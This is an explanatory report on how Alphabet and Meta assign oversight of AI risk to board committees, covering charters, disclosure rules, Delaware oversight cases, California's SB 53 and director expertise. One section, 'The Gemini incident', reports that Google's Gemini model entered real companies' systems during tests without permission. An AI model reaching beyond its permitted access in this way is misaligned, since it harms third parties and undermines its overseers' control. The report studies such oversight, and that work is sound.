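# How Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia assign AI oversight to board committees

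## What board committees do, and how to judge their oversight of AI

Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Amazon and Nvidia are among the largest companies on the US stock market. Each develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or supplies the chips and data centres that others need to develop it. Each company's shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and supervises management. Directors do much of this supervision in small committees, each responsible for particular subjects. The five boards assign AI oversight differently, and two of them, Alphabet's and Meta's, restructured their committees in 2025.

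The choice of committee matters most for advanced-AI risk, meaning the risk of severe harm from frontier AI, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, or models acting outside human control. Managers normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release, often under a safety framework. This is the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. The same managers are responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals. Within the company, only directors have authority over these managers, and outsiders have to judge the directors' work largely from committee charters and proxy statements.

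### How a board divides its work

The full board has final authority. Nasdaq, where all five companies list their shares, requires most boards to have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors with no ties to the company that would disqualify them under the exchange's tests. It also requires an audit committee of at least three independent directors to oversee financial reporting and the outside auditor. Independent directors must also handle executive pay and the choice of board candidates. Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by a single shareholder or group from the rules on board majority, pay and nominations. Boards can set up any other committees they like, such as ones for risk, technology or public policy.

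Management, which reports to the board, runs the tests, writes the policies and signs off on products. *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, by the law firm Wachtell Lipton on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the usual view that boards "cannot and should not be involved in day-to-day risk management". A committee that oversees AI therefore leaves model evaluation to management. Its members hear reports, ask questions, approve or reject policies and, if the board has given them the power, refuse permission.

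The number of S&P 500 companies that name a board committee for AI more than tripled in a year, and they most often chose the audit committee, according to a finding by the accounting firm EY cited in Morrison (2025), *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways*. This choice makes some sense because audit committees already deal with controls and compliance, but the expertise that regulators look for on them is in accounting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires companies to disclose whether the audit committee has a "financial expert". The rule, published in the eCFR as *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, defines that person by knowledge of accounting principles, financial statements and internal controls, and has no equivalent for AI.

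### What companies must disclose, and what stays private

A committee charter is the board-approved text that sets out a committee's duties, membership and powers. A proxy statement is the document a US listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. It describes the board, its committees and the items shareholders will vote on, and gives the company's own account of how the committees work.

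Since 2010 that account has had to cover risk. The SEC added the requirement, now paragraph (h) of Item 407, in *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements*, a rule it adopted in December 2009. Companies must disclose the extent of the board's role in risk oversight, "such as how the board administers its oversight function". The paragraph is short and gives companies a lot of discretion over what to disclose. *Staff Comments* (2023), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, describes about three dozen letters in which SEC staff asked companies for more detail, including whether and why the full board keeps oversight of certain material risks.

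Item 407 does not mention AI. Neither the SEC nor Nasdaq requires a board to assign AI to a committee, or to state that it has not done so. By contrast, a separate SEC rule, Item 106, requires companies to describe the board's oversight of cyber risk in their annual reports. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has recommended similar disclosures for AI, including how boards oversee its deployment, but its recommendations do not bind the SEC.

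Item 407(b)(3) requires companies to name the members, say how often they met and describe the committee's functions only for the audit, nominating and compensation committees. A board that assigns AI oversight to an optional committee can lawfully leave out how often that committee met. The SEC's related instruction about whether charters are available online covers the same three committees. Companies often disclose these details about other committees voluntarily, but they can choose which ones to include.

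Neither document contains minutes, briefing papers or a record of decisions. A shareholder can learn that a committee "reviews" AI risk, but not whether its members saw the results of dangerous-capability tests before a release, or whether anyone objected. Boards give some further detail when a shareholder proposal (a resolution, usually not binding, that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting) forces them to print a reply. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the federal rule behind such proposals, so boards may publish fewer of these replies.

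### The duty of oversight

Besides disclosure, corporate law requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to respond to warnings. This duty of oversight comes from Delaware, where Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are incorporated, and from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company whose illegal payments to doctors cost it about $250 million. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, not just poor judgment, and for two decades they almost never could.

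The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the doctrine in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no protocol for regular food-safety reports, and that its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests. Managers did report to the board on operations, but they decided whether to raise food safety. The court held that this was not enough for a risk it called "essential and mission critical" (quoted in a case note on JD Supra). The bar remains low, however, because directors owe a good faith effort, which the court explained as "i.e., try" (quoted in Jones Day, 2019).

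Two years later the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The court let most of the case proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second. Boeing's audit committee had a general brief for risk, but on the facts alleged, no committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety and no committee's charter mentioned it. The directors later settled for $237.5 million.

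These cases are clearly relevant to a company whose main safety question is what its models can do, but they have limits. Both rulings came before trial, so the judges assumed the shareholders' allegations were true and didn't decide whether they were. Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021) notes that even the Boeing judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law". Delaware judges are also much more willing to hold directors to account when a company breaks the law than when a business risk turns out badly. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses for roughly that reason. A board that oversaw a reckless but legal model release might well escape liability.

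The suit over Facebook's privacy practices shows how much difference a specific legal obligation makes. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, placed the company under a privacy order. In 2018 the agency began investigating whether Facebook had complied, and in 2019 the board approved a $5 billion settlement. Shareholders sued directors and officers for breach of fiduciary duty. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the SEC, reports that the court refused in May 2023 to dismiss the main claims, that the trial opened on 16 July 2025, and that the next morning the parties agreed in principle to settle. The defendants deny any wrongdoing, and the court never ruled on whether they had neglected their duties.

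The filing also describes how shareholders obtained evidence. Before the main case began, three of them used Section 220, a Delaware statute, to demand internal records, and obtained 4,675 documents totaling 33,888 pages. By trial the plaintiffs had over 1.7 million documents and had questioned 27 witnesses under oath. Charters and proxy statements leave this material out, and it took seven years of litigation to get it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their safety oversight in a form they can hand over when shareholders ask.

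Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so its directors owe their duties under Washington law. Washington judges often look to Delaware decisions but need not follow them.

### Newer rules in Europe and California

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Signatories must define responsibilities for that risk at every level, from the board to operational teams, and give the people responsible adequate resources. In one arrangement that the code presumes to be sufficient, a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees systemic risk. A senior executive who does not also run research or product development supports and monitors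 the work.

This comes closest to requiring a committee for AI, but it allows alternatives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and Nvidia was not on the European Commission's list of signatories published that August.

California's SB 53, a binding law that took effect in January 2026, applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. The law lets developers choose those practices and does not mention board committees. A less noticed provision, which may matter more to directors, requires these developers to run an anonymous channel through which staff working on safety can report dangers.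 Developers must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework now also breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The fine is trivial for companies of this size, but the violation may matter more under the duty of oversight, because a board that ignored repeated breaches would look more like Facebook's under the FTC order than like Citigroup's before the financial crisis. No court has yet decided this question.

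### How many boards disclose oversight of AI

Estimates of how many companies disclose board oversight of AI vary widely, mostly because they cover different groups. Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, reviewed the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, an index of the biggest US companies, for the proxy adviser Glass Lewis. She found that 54% disclosed board-level oversight of AI. Of those, 63% named a committee and 37% the full board, so about a third of the index had publicly assigned oversight to a committee. ISS-Corporate, an arm of the rival adviser ISS, found that 22% of the S&P 500 disclosed board oversight in 2025. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap*, which includes much smaller companies, reports such disclosure at 245 of 3,048 companies, or 8%.

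Disclosure is a weak measure of oversight. Wenger's review counted Meta among the companies with committee oversight of AI because of its privacy and compliance committee, which Meta has since replaced. Even so, she thought some investors would find Meta's disclosure insufficient given how much AI it uses. According to her survey figures, 65% of US investors wanted every company to disclose clearly how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the responsibility set out in a charter or similar document.

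Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, asks for less than that. Its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* call on every company that develops or uses AI to disclose the board's role clearly, including how directors keep up with the technology. Companies may assign oversight to particular directors, the full board, a separate committee or an existing one. Glass Lewis will generally not recommend votes against directors over AI unless there has been a material incident. It may do so where poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders". It is stricter about environmental and social risks. It wants responsibility for overseeing them set out in charters or other governing documents, and will generally oppose the governance committee's chair at a large company that discloses nothing about the board's role.

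So the Glass Lewis policy applies only after shareholders have been harmed. If a company's AI model helped someone attack a hospital, the policy would not clearly apply unless the share price fell. The policy also won't last long in its present form, because Glass Lewis plans to stop offering standard voting guidelines in 2027 and move clients to guidelines of their own, according to *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025).

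### A dedicated committee at OpenAI

OpenAI has gone further than any of these rules require. In May 2024 its board created a Safety and Security Committee that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four months later the board reconstituted the committee without him, under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee's powers became part of the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. Under those terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's. Most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring,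 so the two boards are less separate than this arrangement suggests.

### Six questions for each company

The cases, the newer rules and OpenAI's example suggest six questions to ask about Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Where a company's documents lack the information, the fair answer is "not disclosed" rather than "no".

1. Is AI in the committee's written mandate? A charter is better evidence than a proxy statement, because the board has to approve any change to it, while a company can drop a sentence from next year's proxy statement without a vote. General words such as "risk" or "technology" count for something, but Boeing's directors had general words too. The wording should also reach dangerous capabilities, and not just privacy or legal compliance.

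2. Does the committee have time? Meeting counts help, where companies give them, and so does the length of the committee's other duties. An audit committee has financial results to go through every quarter whatever happens in AI, and a frontier developer may release several models between two scheduled meetings.

3. Does it have expertise? The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), an article by EY, found that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting one or more directors with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, but that only 5% of all directors carried the label. It is a loose one. Someone who has run a business that sells AI may never have read a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. A charter that lets the committee hire its own advisers makes up for some of this.

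4. Is it independent? Stock-exchange tests deal mainly with jobs, payments and family ties. Judges look further: in Marchand the court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell, and whose name was on a college building that the family had helped fund. Investments in other AI companies deserve the same scrutiny.

5. What information reaches it? Blue Bell's board heard only what managers chose to pass on. Better signs are a fixed schedule of reports, a named executive who must deliver them, a duty to report serious incidents at once, and direct access to safety staff.

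6. Can it stop or delay a release? A duty to "review" or "discuss" gives a committee no such power. The full board can always instruct the chief executive to wait, but a committee without a veto of its own must first persuade the other directors, perhaps within days of a launch. OpenAI's committee has that power in writing.

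## Alphabet: a new risk committee whose charter does not mention AI

Before October 2025, Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee handled much of the board's work on AI. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024), the board's chair, John Hennessy, wrote that regular reports from this committee and from senior managers had kept the board "deeply involved in the oversight of the company's AI strategy". The proxy statement's summary of the committee's duties included data privacy and security, competition, compliance, civil and human rights, and sustainability. It did not mention AI by name, though AI can do harm in several of these areas.

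On 22 October 2025 Alphabet's board turned the old committee into the Audit Committee and created a Risk and Compliance Committee to take over legal and regulatory matters. Neither committee's charter mentions AI.

### Where the new committee came from

In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Hennessy presents the new committee as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight". But Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told a judge on 8 July 2025 that the committee "is a hundred percent this lawsuit", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). He did not believe the company would have agreed to it without the lawsuit, and he said the two sides had fought harder over the committee than over the money.

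Like the Boeing and Facebook cases, this was a derivative suit, brought on the company's behalf. Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for Bucks County employees, filed it in December 2021. They alleged that Alphabet's directors and officers had let Google incur huge antitrust liabilities in search, advertising and its app store. The defendants denied any wrongdoing.

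Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) required the board to move "certain regulatory and compliance matters" from the old committee's charter to a new committee, and to rename the old one. Alphabet also had to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years, an average of at least $50 million a year. Feldman told the court that Alphabet had already spent $78 million in 2024 on the closest comparable programme. The new committee was therefore more clearly a new concession than the spending was.

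In July 2025 Alphabet (2025) told the court that the committee was "not currently in place". The judge gave final approval on 30 September, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that she entered judgment on 22 October. The board adopted the new charter the same day.

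The committee exists to keep Alphabet out of legal trouble, and AI came up in the case as a legal risk. Scott+Scott, the pension funds' lawyers, warned in *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) that Alphabet could use its market dominance to unfairly promote its own AI products. Feldman said that in two years most of the $500 million "could go to AI regulation in Europe".

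A compliance committee can still be useful for safety. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act make some safety work legally required, and a committee that watches for legal risk should hear about failures to meet those requirements. It has less reason to look at a release that is dangerous but legal.

A board can normally dissolve an optional committee whenever it likes, but the settlement requires Alphabet to keep this one until at least autumn 2029, four years after final approval, and the court can enforce the terms.

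### What the charter lets the committee do

Under Alphabet's charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, the committee helps the board oversee the company's "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" and its compliance with the law. A serious AI accident could easily fall under all four types of risk, so the charter's failure to mention AI does not exclude it from the committee's oversight.

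The committee must meet at least four times a year and keep minutes. It periodically reviews the main risks and what managers are doing about them, monitors compliance programmes, and checks what Alphabet tells investors about risk. At least once a year, it reviews how well the company's code of conduct is working.

The committee can investigate any matter brought to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. It can hire and dismiss its own advisers at the company's expense, so it could pay outside specialists to check a test of an AI model's dangerous capabilities without asking the chief executive. Managers with authority over risk and compliance may contact the committee personally at any time.

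The charter is much weaker on what managers must tell the committee without being asked. They report "as necessary or appropriate". No named executive has to report on AI, and nobody has to tell the committee about a serious incident within a set time. The committee can make recommendations to the full board but cannot delay a product on its own.

Under its charter, the Risk and Compliance Committee "shall not be responsible for oversight of any risks and compliance matters" that the board or another committee oversees directly. If the full board oversees AI, as Alphabet says it does, the committee can fairly argue that it has no responsibility for AI.

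The division of responsibility between the new committee and the Audit Committee is also unclear. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, which the board revised on the same day, covers financial matters and the reliability, continuity and capacity of the company's operations and infrastructure. It also still has the Audit Committee discuss Alphabet's "major risk exposures" with management. Both committees therefore have a claim to operational risk. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* don't clarify the division. The board last revised them in January 2026, three months after creating the new committee, but their list of standing committees omits it, probably because of a drafting error.

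### The same three directors on both committees

Roger Ferguson, Martin Chávez and Robin Washington make up both committees, and Ferguson chairs both. The reform gave risk a separate agenda but added no directors to work on it.

Alphabet reports that in 2025 its Audit Committee met thirteen times and its Risk and Compliance Committee met once. The new committee was only ten weeks old at the end of the year, so the single meeting proves little. The 2026 count will be better evidence and should appear in next spring's proxy statement.

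Washington and Ferguson may have too little time for the committee's work. Washington is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce, a large software company. She also chairs Alphabet's compensation committee, which met five times in 2025 and made eighteen further decisions in writing. Ferguson is chief investment officer of a venture capital firm and sits on two other public companies' boards.

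Most of the board's computing experts sit on other committees. Hennessy, who chairs the nominating and governance committee, is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, both have master's degrees in computer science. They sit on an executive committee with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who trained as an engineer. That committee did not meet in 2025.

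Chávez is the exception, with a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences. He was once chief information officer of Goldman Sachs. Ferguson is an economist and lawyer who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Washington has worked mostly in corporate finance. Both are well qualified to supervise audits and compliance.

Frances Arnold is perhaps the most interesting absence from the risk committee. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and uses AI to design enzymes, so she should be better placed than most directors to question a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. She sits only on the nominating and governance committee. Any director may attend any committee's meetings, so Arnold and Hennessy could join a discussion of AI risk, but nobody has to invite them. No director's published biography mentions experience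 testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

All three members of the risk committee are independent under Nasdaq's rules. But Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of the voting power, through shares that carry ten votes each, so they largely decide who stays on the board. At the July hearing, Judge Rita Lin saw real value in the new committee. She also pointed out that the suit's central allegation was that insiders had captured the board, which a new committee does not directly address.

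### Proposal 12 and the case for a written mandate

At the annual meeting in June 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal to add AI to the Audit Committee's charter. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education, a Canadian group, filed Proposal 12 on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. The group asked the board to give the committee formal oversight of the responsible development and deployment of AI, including risks to human rights. The committee would also have discussed significant matters of AI strategy, policy and regulation with the full board.

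The filers complained that in October 2025 the board had removed civil and human rights from its committees' duties, where they had been since 2020. The complaint is right in substance, since the 2024 proxy statement lists civil and human rights among the old committee's responsibilities and neither current charter contains the words. The settlement required the board to move regulatory and compliance matters but contained nothing about dropping human rights, so it doesn't obviously explain the deletion.

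The filers also pointed to companies such as Microsoft that have given a committee responsibility for AI. They cited the derivative settlement as a warning about poor AI governance, but this argument was weaker because the case was about antitrust.

Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, saying that the full board already oversees AI strategy and risk and discusses AI "regularly and extensively". The Risk and Compliance Committee covers AI-related risks "as needed", the Audit Committee covers infrastructure, and the compensation committee covers AI talent. The board argued that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change, and that its members' technical expertise made a written mandate unnecessary.

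Full-board oversight has advantages. Only the full board can order the chief executive to hold back a model, and it includes Hennessy, Arnold and the founders, whose knowledge the risk committee lacks. Full-board oversight also makes every director responsible for AI.

But the full board met only eight times in 2025 and also had to cover the rest of Alphabet's business. The guidelines define the board's risk duties by what could hurt Alphabet's finances, operations, plans or reputation, so harm to outsiders matters only when it could also hurt the company. Pichai, whose managers build and release the models, is also one of the directors who oversee that work. The independent directors meet without him at every regular board meeting, but Alphabet does not disclose whether they discuss AI safety then.

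The flexibility argument is poor because the risk committee's charter already lets it take up any other topic that it or the board chooses, and adding AI to the list would not change that. The board could name frontier AI in a charter, since it already writes specific duties into them. The Audit Committee's charter, for example, has it review policies on foreign-currency hedging and approve the use of swaps, a kind of financial contract.

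In the antitrust case, the pension funds' lawyers, Scott+Scott, argued that under the old arrangement legal risk was "merely one among many responsibilities" of a committee busy with accounting. Alphabet settled by giving legal risk its own committee. AI risk is now in much the same position as legal risk was before the settlement, except that no charter mentions it.

Proposal 12 was flawed too, because it chose the Audit Committee, which is the busiest on the board and now deals mainly with finance. The Risk and Compliance Committee has the same members, so the choice would not have changed who did the work, but it would have put AI on a more crowded agenda. A better amendment would add advanced-AI risk to the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter, require regular reports on it, and leave the final decision with the full board.

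The proposal won 3.73% of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial-data vendor. The vendor estimates that support was 11.5% excluding the ten-vote shares, assuming their holders all voted with the board. Other shareholders also rejected the proposal by a wide margin, so the founders' control doesn't explain its defeat.

The same shareholders were friendlier to other proposals on AI:

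| Proposal | 2025 vote | 2026 vote | 2026 estimate without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | no vote listed | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | no vote listed | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 12.31% | 12.21% | 37.6% |

Investors may prefer asking for a report to telling a board how to arrange its committees. Some may also have thought the new risk committee had addressed the complaint. Proposal 12 cannot have prompted the board to create that committee, although the vendor suggests it did. The board had approved the settlement in April 2025, and the proposal's text refers to the changes made that October.

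### Who decides when a model reaches a threshold

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, publishes the Frontier Safety Framework. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra safeguards could add substantially to the risk of severe harm. Google tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels.

Under the February 2025 version, a corporate governance body must approve the plan for responding when a model triggers one of these warnings. That version gives three examples of such bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. None is the board or a board committee. Before general release of a model that has reached a critical level, the appropriate body must also accept the safety case, the argument that the safeguards are good enough. A September 2025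 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside Google.

The Trust & Compliance Council offers a possible route to the board. Under the antitrust settlement, Alphabet must maintain this council to assist the Risk and Compliance Committee. The council includes senior vice presidents who report directly to Pichai, and it meets at least quarterly. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, co-chairs it and also oversees the teams responsible for content policy and responsible AI development. If the council approved a response plan for a dangerous model, Walker could take the matter directly to the directors.

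But he would not have to, because neither the settlement's terms for the council nor the committee's charter requires anyone to tell directors that a model has reached a threshold. The link to the board would be even weaker if one of DeepMind's own councils made the decision.

In its reply to the misinformation proposal, Alphabet wrote that "various internal committees" oversee its management of AI risk, and that they include members of senior management and of the board. This could mean that independent directors take part, or only that Pichai does, since he is both a senior manager and a director.

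### The Gemini incident

In 2026 Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September that three companies were involved. Incidents like this are among the main risks of advanced AI, and this one affected people who had no part in the tests.

Under the charters, the Risk and Compliance Committee has the strongest claim to oversee a test that enters another company's systems without permission. The entry creates legal and reputational risk, and weak controls on the test are an operational problem. The Audit Committee has a weaker claim because its charter is about keeping Alphabet's own infrastructure running.

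The 2026 proxy statement complicates this by listing "data privacy, including cybersecurity" among the full board's subjects. If that covers attacks by Alphabet's models as well as attacks on Alphabet, the exclusion clause could relieve the committee of responsibility. Alphabet's documents don't settle the question, but the more natural reading is that the committee should examine what went wrong and the full board should decide whether such tests can continue.

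Those documents don't show whether any directors reviewed the incident. Alphabet sent out its latest proxy statement in April 2026, months before the report, and the next is due in spring 2027. SEC rules won't specifically require Alphabet to describe a review in that one either. However, the committee must keep minutes, and shareholders' lawyers would probably ask for those first if a similar intrusion led to a lawsuit over the duty of oversight.

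## Meta: generative AI as a compliance matter, frontier models as strategy

On 1 June 2025, almost five months before Alphabet's restructuring, Meta's board replaced its Audit & Risk Oversight Committee and Privacy & Product Compliance Committee with an Audit & Privacy Committee and a Risk & Strategy Committee. The Audit & Privacy Committee oversees generative AI as one of several areas of product compliance.

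Meta's full board oversees frontier models. In the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, writes that the board oversaw its AI strategy, including "the development of frontier models". He mentions them alongside hiring, products and data centres. A separate paragraph on safety in his letter deals with young users and abuse on Meta's platforms. Neither new committee's charter mentions severe harm from frontier AI.

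### What changed in the charters

Under Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024), the old committee helped the board oversee product compliance, including "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". The word "development" covered models that Meta had not yet released. But the phrase appeared only in the statement of purpose, and none of the committee's twelve numbered duties mentioned AI.

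Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) mentions AI in a single clause, which has the committee oversee product compliance in areas such as cybersecurity, "generative AI" and the well-being of young people, along with general compliance with the law. At least once a year, the committee must review Meta's programme for following legal requirements, which should include AI laws such as California's SB 53.

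Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) is two pages long and does not mention AI. The committee reviews strategic initiatives, including in technology and product development, and advises the board on balancing growth "with the Company's risk exposures". This advisory role is the closest either of the two charters comes to the choice a board faces over a powerful but risky model. But it covers risks to Meta rather than to the public, and the charter doesn't require managers to report anything specific.

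The new charters also dropped some useful general duties. Meta's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024) required yearly reviews of enterprise and cybersecurity risks, whether or not they involved a product. Both old committees had to meet every quarter and keep minutes, and could investigate with full access to records and staff. The new charters omit the requirement to keep minutes and the power to investigate, and let each committee decide how often to meet. The practical loss may be small, since boards normally keep minutes and Delaware law gives directors a right to inspect company records.

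Meta's audit committee charter once came closer to covering advanced-AI risk. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data, more than 45% of independent shareholders supported a proposal for a risk committee, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2021). That year the company gave its audit committee a duty to review, at least annually, the main ways its services could "facilitate harm or undermine public safety". That duty would fit the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon. It was gone from the charter by 2024, and the board did not restore it in 2025.

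### Detailed oversight of privacy

The Audit & Privacy Committee's charter also shows that Meta's board knows how to write detailed oversight duties. It has done so for privacy because the FTC required it to. The agency's 2019 settlement with Facebook led to a new privacy order in 2020, which the FTC (2020) described as restructuring privacy "from the corporate board-level down". The charter treats the two subjects very differently:

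| | Privacy | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings from managers | Every quarter | No schedule |
| Outside assessor | Reports every quarter and meets directors without management | None |
| Executive in charge | Committee approves the choice and alone can remove the person | None named |
| Written programme | Committee receives it at least once a year | None required |
| Members' knowledge | Must understand privacy policies and compliance programmes | No requirement |

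The quarterly briefings must cover new privacy risks and existing ones that managers have not fixed. Every two years the assessor completes a full assessment and discusses it with the committee, including any problems with management. Managers must then bring the committee a plan to fix what the assessor found. The committee also approves the choice of assessor, and only a majority of its members can remove the assessor.

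These rules make it harder for managers to hide bad news. An assessor who meets directors alone can tell them what managers left out, and a privacy officer whom the chief executive cannot fire has less reason to stay quiet.

The board could adopt similar rules for frontier AI without waiting for a regulator. Managers would report the results of dangerous-capability tests, an outside evaluator would meet the directors alone, and the committee would have to agree before anyone removed the executive in charge of testing. Managers should also have to notify the committee before releasing a model that has reached a risk threshold.

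### Fewer meetings, and little expertise in AI safety

Meta reports that the Audit & Privacy Committee met five times in 2025 after its creation in June, and that the Risk & Strategy Committee met twice. The two committees they replaced had met nine times in total in the first five months of the year. The new committees met less often, with seven meetings in seven months, even though one of them had taken over both the audit and the privacy work. Some of the drop may be seasonal, because audit committees are busy with the annual accounts early in the year.

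Nancy Killefer, a former McKinsey partner and Treasury official, chairs the Audit & Privacy Committee. Peggy Alford, the chief financial officer of eBay, and John Arnold, an investor who made his name in energy trading, joined in May 2026. The charter requires members to have relevant privacy and compliance experience. All three have strong financial backgrounds, but their published biographies don't mention any work on AI.

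The Risk & Strategy Committee has more expertise in technology. Its chair, Charles Songhurst, is a technology investor who once ran corporate strategy at Microsoft, and he is the only director whose biography lists experience in AI. Marc Andreessen has a computer science degree, co-founded the web-browser company Netscape and runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Arnold sits on both committees. The fourth member, Dana White, runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts business. White missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which Meta attributes to unavoidable conflicts.

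Songhurst and Andreessen are well placed to question managers about where AI is heading. However, as at Alphabet, no director's biography mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities. Both committees can hire outside advisers at Meta's expense, which would be the easiest way to add that expertise.

### Zuckerberg's control of the board

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, held 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, almost all through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can decide every election to the board. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records the re-election of John Elkann, who sits on the committee for pay and nominations. If all the ten-vote shares backed the board's candidates, about 56% of the other votes opposed him.

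Nasdaq exempts Meta from some independence rules because Zuckerberg controls it, but the company has chosen to have a board where every other director meets the exchange's independence tests. The independent directors meet without management at every regular board meeting. Kimmitt can call a special meeting and put items on the agenda himself, so Zuckerberg can't stop the board from discussing a dangerous model.

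Zuckerberg could, however, replace directors who tried to block its release. The full board can remove members of the Risk & Strategy Committee at any time, but it can remove members of the Audit & Privacy Committee only if the nominations committee recommends it. That protection lasts only until the next annual meeting, when Zuckerberg's votes could end their terms as directors.

His control is also likely to last. In May 2026 a shareholder proposal to change the two-class share structure failed, although, on the same assumption about the ten-vote shares, about 85% of the other votes supported it. Five months later, according to Meta's *Information Statement* (2026), entities he controls approved a new class of non-voting shares in writing, without a shareholder meeting. Meta can use these shares to raise money and pay staff without diluting his votes. A special committee of independent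 directors had unanimously recommended the plan. Meta's board can therefore put independent directors in charge of a sensitive question, and it could do the same for a dangerous model.

### Directors' business ties

Several directors have business links with Meta. In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, a start-up in which Andreessen's firm had a stake. It also invested in funds run by NFDG, another venture capital firm, including an entity in which the director Patrick Collison had an interest. Meta pays White's company under a sponsorship agreement. The board considered these and other links and found that none interferes with the directors' independent judgment.

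That finding is reasonable for routine dealings, such as the advertising that several directors' companies buy from Meta on standard terms. The WaveForms purchase deserves more attention, because Andreessen sits on the committee that reviews new lines of business and his firm can profit when large companies buy AI start-ups. A director in that position may be less willing to slow the industry down. When Meta discusses his independence, it doesn't disclose whether he stayed out of the decision to buy WaveForms.

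The largest disclosed business link ended in May 2026, when Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, left the Audit & Privacy Committee. Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, and the committee's duties include approving deals with directors' companies.

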